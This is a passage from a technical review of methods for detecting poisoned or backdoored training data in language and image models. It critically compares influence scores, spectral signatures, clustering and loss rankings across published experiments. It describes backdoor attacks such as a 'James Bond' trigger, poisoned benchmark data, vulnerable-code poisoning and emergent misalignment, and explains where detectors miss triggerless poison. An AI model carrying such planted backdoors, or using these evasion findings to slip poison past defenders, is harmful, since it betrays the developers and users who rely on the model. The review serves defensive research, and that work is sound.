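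The combined rule's results may explain this. Li doesn't define the rule, but it may flag every example that either of the other rules flags. If so, the voting rule must have added at least 50 of its 67 false alarms, since the variance rule has only 17. That matches the 50 errors. Voting would then have caught all 33 poisoned examples but also flagged 50 clean ones, for a precision of 40% and an F1 of 57%. The 95.0% may instead be a misprint. Either way, the experiment needs to be rerun before anyone relies on the headline F1 of 95.2%.

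The variance rule also fits poorly with the original idea. Two of the six changes, paraphrasing and reordering clauses, shouldn't reverse a review's meaning, so a clean example with a score of 2 might keep that score under those two and get -2 under the other four, a variance of 3.6. A poisoned example whose score never changes has a variance of 0, so the rule would rank it last.

The rule could still work if poisoned examples have much larger scores. A poisoned example with scores of 10, 14, 6, 12, 8 and 10 has a variance of 6.7, even though its scores never change sign. But then the rule may mainly be measuring the size of an example's influence, and ranking the examples by their scores on the unchanged inputs might work as well. Li's cross-validation sets thresholds on two kinds of change and tests them on the third. The average F1 of 86% shows that the result doesn't depend on one kind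 of change, but the cross-validation doesn't test either possibility.

Li also reports that removing the 50 flagged examples and retraining brought the model's predictions back to the level of a clean model, but poisoning had shifted them only slightly. In the full attack, with 50,000 training examples, poisoning raised the share of positive predictions over 32 test tasks from 62.1% to 64.4%, and by no more than 12 percentage points on any one task.

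The method would be slow on larger data sets. Scoring 1,000 examples took up to four hours on one A100, a data-centre chip. At the same rate, 50,000 examples would take about eight days, even for a model far smaller than Llama-2-7B.

The full procedure needed too much memory for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, so Li applied a simple percentile cut-off to the influence scores. At a poison rate of 5%, recall was 100% and precision 5.9%, so the cut-off flagged about 85% of the data (5% divided by 5.9%). Li describes the cut-off as "15% low", which fits if it left only the lowest-scoring 15% unflagged. Li doesn't give the size of the data set, so it is hard to judge how meaningful the full recall is. With five poisoned examples among 100, flagging 85 at random would catch all five 44% of the time.

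### Why the attack on maths problems disappeared

Li's other test used the 7,473 training problems from GSM8K, a school maths dataset. Li changed the names in 1% of them to "James Bond" and replaced the answers with "James Bond always wins." The model was DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, and the queries were the first 100 test problems, with and without "What is the opposite of" in front. Choosing these queries didn't require knowing the trigger.

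Six of the ten highest-ranked training examples were poisoned, as were 11 of the top 50 and 15 of the top 100. A random sample of 100 would have contained about one, so the ranking was better than chance, but about 60 of the roughly 75 poisoned examples ranked below the top 100. After Li removed the top 100 and retrained the model, it stopped producing the target output altogether.

This may be because the remaining 60 were too few to plant the backdoor. Attacks can fail abruptly below a certain number of poisoned examples, as Souly and colleagues' attack did between 250 and 100. But the target output had appeared quickly during the original training, which suggests that 75 examples were well above the minimum. In *PoisonForge*, ten poisoned examples among 1,000 were often enough, though for a different kind of attack.

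The 15 may also have caused most of the poisoning's effect. Influence scores are meant to find the examples that matter most, and removing those examples together could have a larger effect than their scores suggest. Rubinstein and Hopkins found in *Rescaled Influence Functions* that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing a set of examples, especially when a model has at least as many parameters as training examples. However, the poisoned GSM8K answers were all identical, so it isn't obvious why 15 of them should matter so much more than the other 60.

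The retraining may also have differed from the original run. Li describes fine-tuning on GSM8K for several epochs, but the listed settings specify one. If the original run was longer than the second, the second model may not have trained long enough to learn the backdoor. Even with identical settings, a different random seed can change the outcome when an attack is close to the minimum needed to succeed.

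Li reports no control that would distinguish these explanations. Removing 100 random examples and retraining would show whether the attack survives retraining. Removing 15 random poisoned examples along with 85 clean ones would show whether it mattered which 15 were removed. Each test would need several random seeds.

In the Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, removing documents chosen by attribution methods worked no better than removing random ones for most of the behaviors tested. In one case, filtering out 10% of the documents didn't make a model say "Your feelings are valid" any less often, even though fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained the relevant words.

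## Choosing a cut-off and comparing the methods fairly

Poisoned examples are usually rare, so a detector's usefulness depends heavily on its false-alarm rate, the share of clean examples it flags. Suppose a training set has 50,000 examples, 500 of them poisoned. A detector with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% flags 450 poisoned examples and 2,475 clean ones, so its precision is only about 15%.

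At lower poison rates, even a very low false-alarm rate can be too high. With 250 poisoned examples in a million, a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% give 225 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, for a precision of 18%. In general, if $e$ is the poison rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the precision is

$$\frac{re}{re+(1-e)f}$$

At 90% recall, the false-alarm rate has to be about 0.9% in the smaller set and 0.02% in the larger one for half the flagged examples to be poisoned.

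The harm from a false alarm depends on what the defender does with the flagged examples. Reading the 2,925 flagged examples in the smaller set would take a person 49 hours at one minute each, and would only help if the reader could recognise a poisoned example, which is hard when the label is correct. Deleting them all would remove 5% of the clean data. A large training set can usually spare that much, unless most of the false alarms are of one kind, such as refusals.

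The harm from missed poisoned examples depends on how many are left and on the attack, so no level of recall is safe against every attack. A recall of 90% leaves 50 poisoned examples in the smaller set and 25 in the larger one. Either number would have been too few for Souly and colleagues' pretraining attack, but more than many of the attacks in *PoisonForge* needed.

### Setting the cut-off

A defender who has some trusted clean examples can score them with the same model and put the cut-off above nearly all of them. If none of $n$ clean examples scores above the cut-off, the defender can be 95% confident only that the false-alarm rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean examples, and 0.02% takes about 15,000. The clean examples also need to cover the same mix of tasks as the training set, because a detector whose cut-off was set using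 only trivia questions may flag every poem.

If the defender has no clean examples, the simplest choice is to flag only as many examples as they can read or do without. A gap in the scores, which GradSentry looks for, would be a better guide, but there may be no gap when poisoned examples are very rare.

Summary measures that cover every possible cut-off can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose the scores of clean and poisoned examples follow two bell curves of the same width, with averages 2.33 standard deviations apart. The AUROC is then 0.95, but a cut-off that catches 90% of the poisoned examples also flags 15% of the clean ones, and in the set of 50,000 the precision would be 6%. Precision measured on a test set with equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples is also misleading, because it doesn't reflect how rare poisoned examples are. A detector with a recall of 90% and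 a false-alarm rate of 5% would have a precision of 95% on such a set.

### A protocol for comparing detectors

A fair comparison follows these rules:

1. Run every method on the same data. Methods that need a trained model should all use the same checkpoint.
2. Compare recall at the same flag budgets, such as 1%, 2% and 5% of the data. If a method returns a group instead of a ranking, give the other methods a budget equal to the size of that group.
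3. Choose all settings without looking at which examples are poisoned. Tuning on one attack is acceptable if the test uses a different one.
4. Run every method on a clean control and report how much it flags.
5. Test several poison rates, including some well below 1%, and repeat each test with several random seeds.
6. Remove the flagged examples, retrain, and measure the attack success rate and the accuracy on ordinary inputs.
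7. Retrain after removing the same number of random examples, and again after removing exactly the poisoned ones.

The choice of checkpoint alone can determine how well a method performs. Wan and colleagues' loss ranking worked reasonably well after two epochs but not after six. With the model from before fine-tuning, they would have had to remove 22.4% of the data to catch half the poisoned examples. Methods designed to run before fine-tuning, such as GraCeFul, can keep their own checkpoint, but the comparison should then include the preliminary training run in the other methods' compute.

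Random removal is a useful baseline because its results are easy to predict. If it removes 5% of the data, it catches about 5% of the poisoned examples, and its precision equals the poison rate. Retraining on the remaining data shows whether having less data alone weakens the attack. Removing exactly the poisoned examples shows the best result any filter could be expected to achieve. Cui and colleagues included this comparison in their tests of CUBE.

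### Rankings by loss and perplexity

Any new detector should also beat rankings by loss and by perplexity, which need only one forward pass per example. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives a text's three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4. Defenders usually measure the perplexity of the input with a separate model, and the loss on the response with the model they are fine-tuning.

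Perplexity seemed promising when attackers used search algorithms that produced broken English. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) added 50 sentences such as "J flows brilliant is great" to a set of film reviews. The sentences made a classifier treat a chosen trigger phrase as positive but contained none of its words, so a search for the phrase would not have found them. They ranked the 6,970 training examples by perplexity under GPT-2. On average over three trigger phrases, the top 622 contained 18 of the 50 poisoned sentences, four times as many as a random selection would contain. The precision was only 2.9%, partly because many real reviews also contain complicated sentences.

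They also ranked examples by how close their activations were to those of misclassified test inputs containing the trigger. This placed 42 of the 50 poisoned examples in the top 1,555. Precision was similar and recall was much higher, but the defender must already know the trigger.

The evidence on loss seems contradictory at first. Li tried Wan and colleagues' loss ranking on a version of the "James Bond" attack with 1,000 poisoned examples among 50,000. None of the 1,000 examples with the highest loss were poisoned. A random 1,000 would have included about 20 poisoned ones, so the poisoned examples must have had unusually low losses.

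Training time could explain the difference. Li fine-tuned for ten epochs, and if the losses come from the end of that run, the model had plenty of time to learn to associate "James Bond" with the label "positive". Li's model was also far smaller than the 3-billion-parameter model Wan and colleagues used for their ranking, and its accuracy on a selection of tasks was about 56.5% with or without fine-tuning. A model this weak may learn one simple rule about a phrase and still do poorly on the clean examples.

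More recent results show that loss ranking can also fail after two epochs. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) hid backdoors in training data that developers have a reason to use, because it also raises a model's score on a public benchmark. They tested perplexity and loss rankings on three of these data sets, comparing the poisoned examples with an equal number of clean ones. They took perplexity from GPT-2 and loss from the model after two epochs of fine-tuning, as Wan and colleagues did. The table shows the results when the highest values count as the most suspicious.

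| Data set | Trigger | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | Perplexity AUROC | Loss AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | Changed format of the answer labels | 24.7 | 20.7 | 0.414 | 0.029 |
| TweetEval (sentiment) | Text about AI | 233.1 | 59.0 | 0.098 | 0.000 |
| FalseReject (open questions) | Harmless questions about preventing self-harm or overdoses | 92.4 | 34.8 | 0.084 | 0.000 |

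An AUROC below 0.5 means that poisoned examples tend to rank below clean ones. At a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, perplexity caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in MMLU and none in TweetEval or FalseReject. In those two sets, the attacker had picked texts that were already about the trigger topic, so there were no odd words to raise their perplexity under GPT-2.

Reversing the loss ranking would have given AUROCs of 0.971, 1.000 and 1.000, and Wu, Hong and colleagues suggest that filtering in this direction may help. But a defender doesn't know in advance which end of the ranking to flag, and choosing the better end after checking the labels would make even a random ranking look slightly better than chance. It would be fairer to split the flag budget between the two ends, or to report results for both.

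In a mixed training set, the low end of the ranking would also contain many clean examples that are easy to predict, such as standard refusals, one-word answers and duplicates. Each of the three tests used clean examples from a single task, so they don't show how poisoned examples would rank against these easy ones.

### Delta-Influence and five other detectors

Few experiments compare influence scores directly with clustering and spectral signatures. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Delta-Influence*, did so on images, and the journal version appeared in 2026. Their method needs one test image that the attack has caused the model to misclassify:

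1. Compute an EK-FAC influence score for every training image, using the misclassified image and its wrong label as the query.
2. Alter the query by blurring, rotating or recolouring the image, for example, and pairing it with a random label. Compute the scores again.
3. Repeat step 2 with several different alterations.
4. Flag each training image whose score falls by more than a threshold in all or nearly all of the repetitions.

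Suppose a poisoned training image has a score of 6 for the original query and scores of -2, -1 and -3 for three altered queries. These are drops of 8, 7 and 9 from the original score. A clean image with an original score of 1 might score 2, -6 and 0 for the same altered queries, which is a rise of 1 and drops of 7 and 1. If the threshold is a drop of 5, the poisoned image exceeds it for all three alterations and the clean image for only the second. A method that used only the second alteration would flag both images.

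Changing the label matters most for recall, because the new query no longer contains the target output that the poisoned images taught. On one attack, changing only the label caught every poisoned image with a precision of 6.3%. Changing only the image caught 26.4% of them, and changing both caught them all with a precision of 13.3%. (Li's text method works the other way round and looks for scores that stay high.)

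The five comparison methods were activation clustering, spectral signatures, EK-FAC scores with a simple cut-off, TRAK scores with a simple cut-off, and a frequency detector. The frequency detector is a classifier that looks for trigger-like patterns in an image's cosine transform.

In the tests on CIFAR-10, 500 of the 50,000 images were poisoned. One attack spread a faint pattern over the whole image, and another put a small patch in the corner. The third, Witches' Brew, makes imperceptible changes to correctly labelled images so that the model misclassifies a particular test image. The table gives each method's recall, then the share of the whole data set it flagged, calculated from the reported precision and recall.

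| Method | Faint pattern: recall | Flagged | Witches' Brew: recall | Flagged | Patch: recall | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 88.3% | 68% | 96.8% | 69% | 88.3% | 25% |
| Activation clustering | 99.1% | 45% | 93.4% | 44% | 94.9% | 43% |
| Frequency detector | 3.2% | 8% | 93.6% | 9% | 72.3% | 9% |
| TRAK | 70.6% | 50% | 49.8% | 50% | 93.6% | 49% |
| EK-FAC | 100% | 34% | 17.4% | 22% | 67.1% | 24% |
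| Delta-Influence | 100% | 8% | 19.4% | 6% | 99.1% | 6% |

Flagging examples at random would give a recall equal to the share flagged. On Witches' Brew, TRAK's recall was no better than this, and EK-FAC's was slightly worse. Delta-Influence had the highest precision on the other two attacks, but on Witches' Brew its precision was 3.3%, compared with 10.2% for the frequency detector.

Li, Li and colleagues counted a defence as successful if the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time after retraining. Delta-Influence met this standard in all six tests, three on CIFAR-10 and three on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. Activation clustering and EK-FAC, the next best methods, each met it in three.

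This comparison breaks several of the rules above. The flag budgets ranged from 6% to 69% of the data, and the thresholds came from grid searches. The influence methods also received a misclassified test image, which activation clustering and spectral signatures don't use.

The two older methods may have done badly partly because of how the experiment used them. With an assumed maximum of 500 poisoned images, the original rule for spectral signatures would have flagged 15% of CIFAR-10. That was enough for Tran and colleagues to catch nearly all the poison, although with different triggers and a different network. Activation clustering flagged over 40% of the data in every test, which suggests that it discarded the smaller cluster in nearly every class. Chen and colleagues proposed checks on cluster size and silhouette score to prevent this.

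### When catching a fifth of the poison was enough

Delta-Influence detected only 19.4% of the images poisoned by the Witches' Brew attack in CIFAR-10, but retraining without them made the attack fail completely. When Li, Li and colleagues instead removed the other 80.6%, the attack still succeeded every time. The result was the same on CIFAR-100, where the method detected 62.4% of the poisoned images. The researchers conclude that only a few of the poisoned images in this attack have any real effect, and that their method finds those.

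This is stronger evidence than Li's experiment with maths problems, which had no such control. But the removal of clean images could also explain the result. Delta-Influence flagged about 2,800 of them, along with the poisoned ones, because they strongly influenced the same prediction. Li, Li and colleagues removed only poisoned images in the comparison. Removing only the 2,800 clean images would distinguish between the two explanations.

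The AUROC for this test was 0.38, which is worse than chance, although the flagged images were three times as likely to be poisoned as randomly selected ones. The ranking put a few important poisoned images near the top and most of the other poisoned images near the bottom. The method would have failed on AUROC alone, but it passed the retraining test.

A known poisoned training image was a less reliable query than a misclassified test image. Starting from the poisoned image, the method found only 8.4% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10, where the attack still worked, but 84.0% on CIFAR-100, where the attack failed.

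Further tests used ImageNette, a set of larger photographs, with about 10% of the images poisoned for the patch attack. Precision was 49%, compared with 17.6% on CIFAR-10. The higher poison rate accounts for the whole improvement, since the false-alarm rate also rose, from 5% of clean images on CIFAR-10 to about 11% on ImageNette. With ten misclassified test images instead of one, precision rose to 67.2%. In the Witches' Brew test on ImageNette, detection usually took half an hour on one A100.

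### DATE-LM and simpler ways of finding unsafe examples

DATE-LM, the benchmark by Jiao and colleagues, provides a more controlled comparison for language models. Every method ranks the same data for the same fine-tuned model, and the main measure, AUPRC, doesn't depend on a cut-off. The hidden unsafe examples have no trigger and make up less than 1% of the data. The queries are 10 to 30 other unsafe examples.

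The next table shows averages over three sources of unsafe examples. "With refusals" marks the tests that added safe refusals to the ordinary data. A random ranking would score below 0.01. Times are in hours on an A6000, a workstation graphics card.

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B, no refusals | With refusals | Hours | Llama-3.1-8B, no refusals | With refusals | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of hidden states | 0.759 | 0.597 | – | 0.989 | 0.585 | – |
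| Dot product of gradients | 0.550 | 0.302 | 1.25 | 0.371 | 0.234 | 8 |
| Cosine of gradients | 0.686 | 0.510 | 1.25 | 0.567 | 0.442 | 8 |
| LESS | 0.695 | 0.481 | 2.5 | 0.627 | 0.372 | 9 |
| DataInf | 0.552 | 0.304 | 10 | – | – | – |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 | 12 | – | – | – |

The simplest method, comparing hidden states, was the best in every column. On the smaller model, EK-FAC took almost ten times as long as the cosine of gradients and did worse. Neither EK-FAC nor DataInf could run on the larger model. For comparison, fine-tuning took about 4 hours for a model of the smaller size and 24 hours for the larger one.

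WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe text, scored 0.827 without refusals and 0.817 with them. It classifies each response by its content, so it can distinguish a harmful answer from a refusal on the same topic. Like the classifier in DABUF, it would probably miss a planted response that looked harmless.

The scores behind these averages differ widely between sources. On the smaller Llama model without refusals, all the gradient methods scored 1.000 on unsafe examples from JailbreakBench, which share a very regular format. They scored between 0.21 and 0.29 on examples from ToxicChat, a collection of real user requests. The choice of query also had a large effect. With Pythia-1B, another small model, LESS scored 0.724 on the third source, XSTest-response, when the queries were examples labelled as unsafe, but 0.006, about the same as a random ranking, when they were the model's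 own unsafe responses.

Jiao and colleagues also removed the 30 highest-ranked examples and retrained. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave the 8-billion-parameter model's responses the worst possible safety score.

| Examples removed | ToxicChat | XSTest-response | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| Top 30 by hidden states | 29.3% | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| Top 30 by WildGuard | 27.3% | 86.0% | 58.7% |
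| Top 30 by LESS | 22.7% | 72.0% | 55.3% |
| All the unsafe examples | 32.0% | 62.0% | 56.0% |

LESS did best of the three methods on every source, although it ranked the unsafe examples less accurately than hidden states did. Jiao and colleagues take this as support for influence methods, and LESS may pick out the examples that do the most damage.

However, some other figures are hard to explain except as chance. Hidden states had an AUPRC of 0.98 on JailbreakBench, so nearly all of the 30 examples removed must have been unsafe, yet the retrained model gave the worst kind of response more often than before. On ToxicChat, removing 30 examples with LESS also worked better than removing all the unsafe ones. Averaging over five rounds of generated responses, as Jiao and colleagues did, doesn't remove the variation between training runs. Several training runs per method, and a control with 30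 random examples removed, would show how large that variation is.

### The families side by side

No published comparison runs all three families on the same poisoned language-model data under rules like these. The closest, by Zhao and colleagues, covers CUBE, GraCeFul and GradSentry but no influence method. On 5,000 CoQA examples, CUBE took 634 to 964 seconds, GraCeFul 306 to 584 and GradSentry 174 to 209. At 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, GradSentry would take about 6 to 14 hours to process a million examples.

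The table below therefore combines results from separate experiments. The entries for access and prior knowledge follow from how each method works. Where the table gives no figure for computation, it lists the main steps the method requires. In the last two columns, a dagger marks an entry that comes from image models, small text classifiers or reasoning. The other entries in those columns come from tests with language models that generate text or code.

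| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Needed in advance | Favourable case | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering activations | Model trained on the suspect data | A training run and one forward pass per example | Class or task labels, and poison in the minority | Wrong labels and a conspicuous trigger within one class† | Clean topics form clusters of their own, and the method discards them |
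| Spectral signatures | Model trained on the suspect data | A training run, one forward pass per example and a matrix decomposition | Class labels and an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples | One strong trigger in a class with little natural variety† | Poor detection without an explicit trigger, even with 20% of the data poisoned |
| Output-layer gradients (GraCeFul, GradSentry) | The model before fine-tuning, with its gradients | One backward pass per example | For GraCeFul, that poison is in the minority | Short answers with the same planted ending | False alarms on clean data, especially from GraCeFul |
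| Clustering response text (RFTC) | A separate reference model | One generated response per example | A reference model that is good at the task | Translation and factual questions | Open-ended tasks with many good answers† |
| Tensor decomposition | Activations from many layers | One forward pass per example and several fits | The number of components, and which of them is the poison | Poison that affects different layers from ordinary topics† | Rare poison that the fitted components leave out† |
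| Influence scores | Trained model with its gradients | 1.25 to 12 GPU hours for 10,000 examples and a 1-billion-parameter model | A bad output, known unsafe examples or trusted clean data | Unsafe examples that resemble the known ones | Refusals on the same topic rank high, and backdoor examples can rank no better than chance |
| Loss or perplexity | Any language model for perplexity, a partly trained one for loss | One forward pass per example | Which end of the ranking is suspicious | Wrong labels, early in training | Poisoned examples rank last |

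The evidence for tensor decomposition is the weakest because it comes from tests on whole models, such as TEN-GUARD's, and tests on single prompts. The failure listed for spectral signatures comes from *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*. The entries for influence scores leave out Delta-Influence, whose results are all on images.

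## Testing the methods on poisons without a fixed trigger

In most of the attacks described so far, the poisoned examples have something in common, such as a phrase in the prompt, a planted sentence in the response or a wrong label. This shared feature moves their activations in the same direction, and clustering and spectral signatures rely on this shift. But an attacker doesn't have to repeat anything. To make a model write insecure code, for example, they can pair ordinary requests with programs that each contain a different flaw.

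In the earlier spectral example, 5% of the examples were poisoned, and a shift of 6 in a single direction added a variance of 1.71. Suppose instead that the poisoned examples form ten equal groups, each shifted by 6 in its own direction, at right angles to the others. Each group is 0.5% of the data, so it adds a variance of only about 0.18 in its direction, too little for spectral signatures to pick out. The poisoned examples also don't form a single cluster, because the centres of any two groups are 8.5 apart, while each is 6 from the centre of the clean data.

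### Vulnerable code for ordinary requests

In August 2025, *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* tested three detectors on an attack with no fixed trigger. Each training example paired a description of a Python task with code that performed it. The attack kept the descriptions but replaced safe code with code that did the same job and had a security flaw. The training set had 1,200 examples, and the poisoned share rose from 0% to 20% in steps of 5 percentage points (60 examples).

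The three models were CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5. All are small by today's standards, and CodeT5+ and AST-T5 have about 220 million parameters each. In each model, an encoder turns the description into activations, and a decoder generates code from them.

The table gives F1 scores. The random column shows the expected score for flagging 10% of the data at random, because spectral signatures flagged about that much in nearly every test. Semgrep is a program that searches code for known insecure patterns.

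| Poison rate | Spectral, CodeBERT | Spectral, CodeT5+ | Spectral, AST-T5 | Random 10% | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| 15% | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.70 |

Spectral signatures clearly beat random flagging only on CodeT5+, where the best F1 was 0.34, with a precision of 50% and a recall of 25%. F1 rose with the poison rate mainly because more of the data was poisoned. At every poison rate, the flagged examples were between 2.1 and 2.8 times as likely to be poisoned as a random example, with no upward trend. This doesn't fit the study's explanation that poison is easier to separate when there is more of it.

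The choice of activation may explain much of the failure. The study took activations from the encoder, which receives only the description, so in a given trained model an example's activation would be the same whether its code was safe or vulnerable. The ranking could reflect which tasks the attacker had chosen, but not the changes made to their code. Activations from the decoder might have worked better.

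For activation clustering, the study combined two ways of reducing the activations to fewer dimensions with two clustering algorithms, and the results depended heavily on the combination. On clean data with CodeT5+, principal component analysis followed by hierarchical clustering flagged about 1% of the examples. K-means with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together, flagged 61%. On AST-T5, principal component analysis with k-means flagged 55% of the clean data.

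The highest F1 scores for activation clustering were 0.34 on CodeT5+ and 0.40 on AST-T5, both with 20% of the examples poisoned. Flagging every example would have scored 0.33 at that poison rate. No combination was consistently best, so a defender would have had no good way to choose one in advance.

Semgrep did better than spectral signatures at every poison rate, and it needs no model. It checks each example for the kind of harm the attacker wants to cause, so the poisoned examples don't have to resemble one another. It caught about 60% of them at every rate, but it also flagged 91 of the 1,200 examples in the clean control. If those shares held at 1% poison, its precision would be only about 7%. The defender also has to know what kind of harm to look for.

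The study measured how closely the models' code matched the reference code, but not how often the models wrote vulnerable code, so it is unclear how well the attack worked. A weak attack might have left little for the detectors to find.

### Earlier results on code completion

Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) had already found that detectors did poorly when they tested them in *You Autocomplete Me* on models that suggest code as a programmer types. The poison made the models recommend an insecure setting in places where programmers ordinarily choose a setting. The eight tests covered two models, two insecure settings, and attacks on either all users or a particular target.

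Activation clustering caught 73% to 100% of the poisoned examples but also flagged 34% to 88% of the clean ones. Spectral signatures caught 39% to 100% of the poisoned examples and flagged 18% to 90% of the clean ones. In six of the eight tests, spectral signatures were no better than random selection, because they flagged at least as large a share of the clean examples as of the poisoned ones.

Both methods, as Schuster and colleagues applied them, also needed examples already known to be poisoned. The spectral signatures method used these to set its threshold. The researchers took the examples from the attacker's own poisoned files, which a real defender would rarely have.

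In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that an attack using ordinary-looking examples survived filtering by four representation-based detectors. However, the detectors used representations from a separate text encoder, and the training sets were entirely poisoned by default.

### f-INE and differences between training runs

Influence scores should suit these attacks better, because poisoned examples don't have to resemble one another to push the model towards the same behavior. But the scores can change between training runs, even when the data stay the same. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) found that, for a small classifier of handwritten digits, swapping the order of two training images greatly changed the influence score of one of them.

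Averaging the effect of removing an example over several training runs can hide how much that effect varies. Suppose removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and otherwise has no effect. Both removals raise accuracy by 0.1 points on average, but a defender who retrains once will probably see an improvement only from removing the first.

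Panda and colleagues therefore define influence by how easily one could tell whether the model had trained on an example. Imagine training many models with the example and many without it, and measuring each model's loss on the query. A cut-off on the loss then sorts the models into two groups. If it misclassifies a share $\alpha$ of the models trained with the example and a share $\beta$ of those trained without it, the influence is

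$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)-\Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If both error rates are 50%, the cut-off is no better than a coin toss and $\mu$ is 0. If both are 16%, $\mu$ is about 2, meaning that the two groups' losses behave like bell curves two standard deviations apart.

Training hundreds of models for every example would take far too long, so f-INE uses checkpoints from a single run. At each checkpoint, it compares the query's gradient with the gradients of two random batches, one that includes the example and one that doesn't. This gives two sets of values, which replace the two groups of models. To reduce the correlation between successive checkpoints, it also subtracts the values obtained from a second training run. It then tries every cut-off and keeps the $\mu$ that is largest in magnitude.

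f-INE can reveal examples that matter only at a few checkpoints, which LESS may score low because it averages over checkpoints. One poisoned example, a story about Joe Biden's childhood with a slightly cynical tone, scored 2.64 with f-INE, which put it in the top 10%, but only 0.04 with LESS.

For the main test, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on LIMA, a set of about 1,000 instructions and responses. They added 100 examples with negative responses, 50 about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion. The queries were ten multiple-choice questions on each subject. The model trained on the poisoned data gave 40% more negative answers about Biden and 60% more about abortion than a model trained on clean data.

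The top 20% of examples ranked by f-INE contained more than 60% of the poisoned Biden examples, compared with 44% for LESS, on average over three training runs. In a dataset of about 1,100 examples, f-INE would have flagged 220 to catch 30 of the 50 poisoned ones, a precision of about 14%. f-INE also did better than LESS on the poisoned abortion examples.

The method needs a query that already shows the bad behavior, in this case questions to which the model gives biased answers. A defender who has such questions knows the subject and could search the training data for its name. Both poisoned Biden examples that Panda and colleagues print mention him by name, so a simple search might well have beaten f-INE. They compared f-INE only with LESS and random selection.

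They also report that f-INE's scores varied less between runs than those of LESS. For each example, they divided the standard deviation of its scores over three runs by the absolute value of their average. Averaged over the whole data set, this ratio was 64% lower for f-INE.

But the ratio can fall without any change in the ranking. Scores of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 have a ratio of 25%. Adding 1 to every example's score would reduce that ratio to about 1% without changing the order of the examples. LESS scores can be close to zero, which inflates the ratio, while f-INE reports the largest value it finds over many cut-offs. The 64% figure therefore doesn't show that f-INE's rankings are more stable.

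The test on handwritten digits is better evidence, because Panda and colleagues compared which examples each method selected in different runs. f-INE's selections were more consistent than those of influence functions, TRAK and TracIn. However, when 20% of the digits had wrong labels, f-INE's recall in finding them was only 0.05% better than TracIn's.

### Choosing what the query measures

Even with the right test question, the ranking depends on which part of the model's answer the query measures. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on school science questions, each with an answer and an explanation. Some training examples had a wrong answer and others had an explanation that didn't match, but none of these had a trigger.

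Four influence methods found the wrong answers with an AUPRC of 0.64 to 0.94 when the query was the model's score for the answer or its margin over the next-best answer. When the query was the loss on the explanation, the AUPRC was only 0.11 to 0.13. The explanation loss worked better for finding mismatched explanations. With plain gradient similarity, its AUPRC was 0.60, compared with 0.24 for the answer margin. The loss on the whole response, a common default, is a poor query for finding wrong answers because the answer may be one token among a hundred.

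In a second test, triggers led to wrong answers only in certain contexts. The training data included these triggers in other contexts with correct answers, so finding a trigger was not enough to identify poisoned examples. The table shows AUPRC with standard deviations over three training runs. A random ranking scored about 0.11.

| Method | Loss on the whole response | Score of the answer |
|---|---|---|
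| TracIn | 0.48 ± 0.22 | 0.87 ± 0.03 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.09 ± 0.01 | 0.22 ± 0.03 |
| TRAK | 0.09 ± 0.00 | 0.19 ± 0.02 |
| LESS | 0.09 ± 0.00 | 0.18 ± 0.02 |

Measuring the answer instead of the whole response made TracIn more accurate and much more stable between runs. Removing the 10% of examples this version ranked highest and retraining reduced the attack success rate from 80.9% to about 5%.

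Comparing hidden states, which uses none of these measures, had an AUPRC of 0.49 (standard deviation 0.28). It also flagged harmless examples containing the trigger about twice as often as random selection did. This supports the earlier suspicion that such comparisons mainly find similar prompts.

### Bad advice with no trigger

Fine-tuning on bad advice about one subject can make a model give harmful answers about many others, an effect called emergent misalignment. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues studied it in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), using data sets of bad advice on cars, careers and education. They built their query from the misaligned model's answers to 44 test questions. Another language model rated the answers, and the query contrasted the worse answers to each question with the better ones.

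When half the career advice was bad and half was good, EK-FAC separated the two with an AUROC of 0.917. WildGuard, the safety classifier that also did well in *DATE-LM*, scored 0.9998 without a query. If EK-FAC's scores followed bell curves, as in the earlier AUROC example, a cut-off that caught 90% of the bad advice would also flag about 25% of the good advice. If only 1% of the examples were bad, less than 4% of those flagged would then be bad.

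EK-FAC was more useful for finding which bad examples did the most harm. A version of OLMo 3 7B trained only on bad career advice gave misaligned answers 45% of the time. Paulo and colleagues removed 20% of the examples in several ways and retrained the model 12 times for each:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | about 45% |
| Highest influence | about 40% |
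| Lowest influence | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |

However, removing only the most influential examples would not have made the model safe, because training on a random 5% of the bad advice, about 300 examples, produced roughly the full effect. These training sets contained no good advice, and including some might have weakened the effect.

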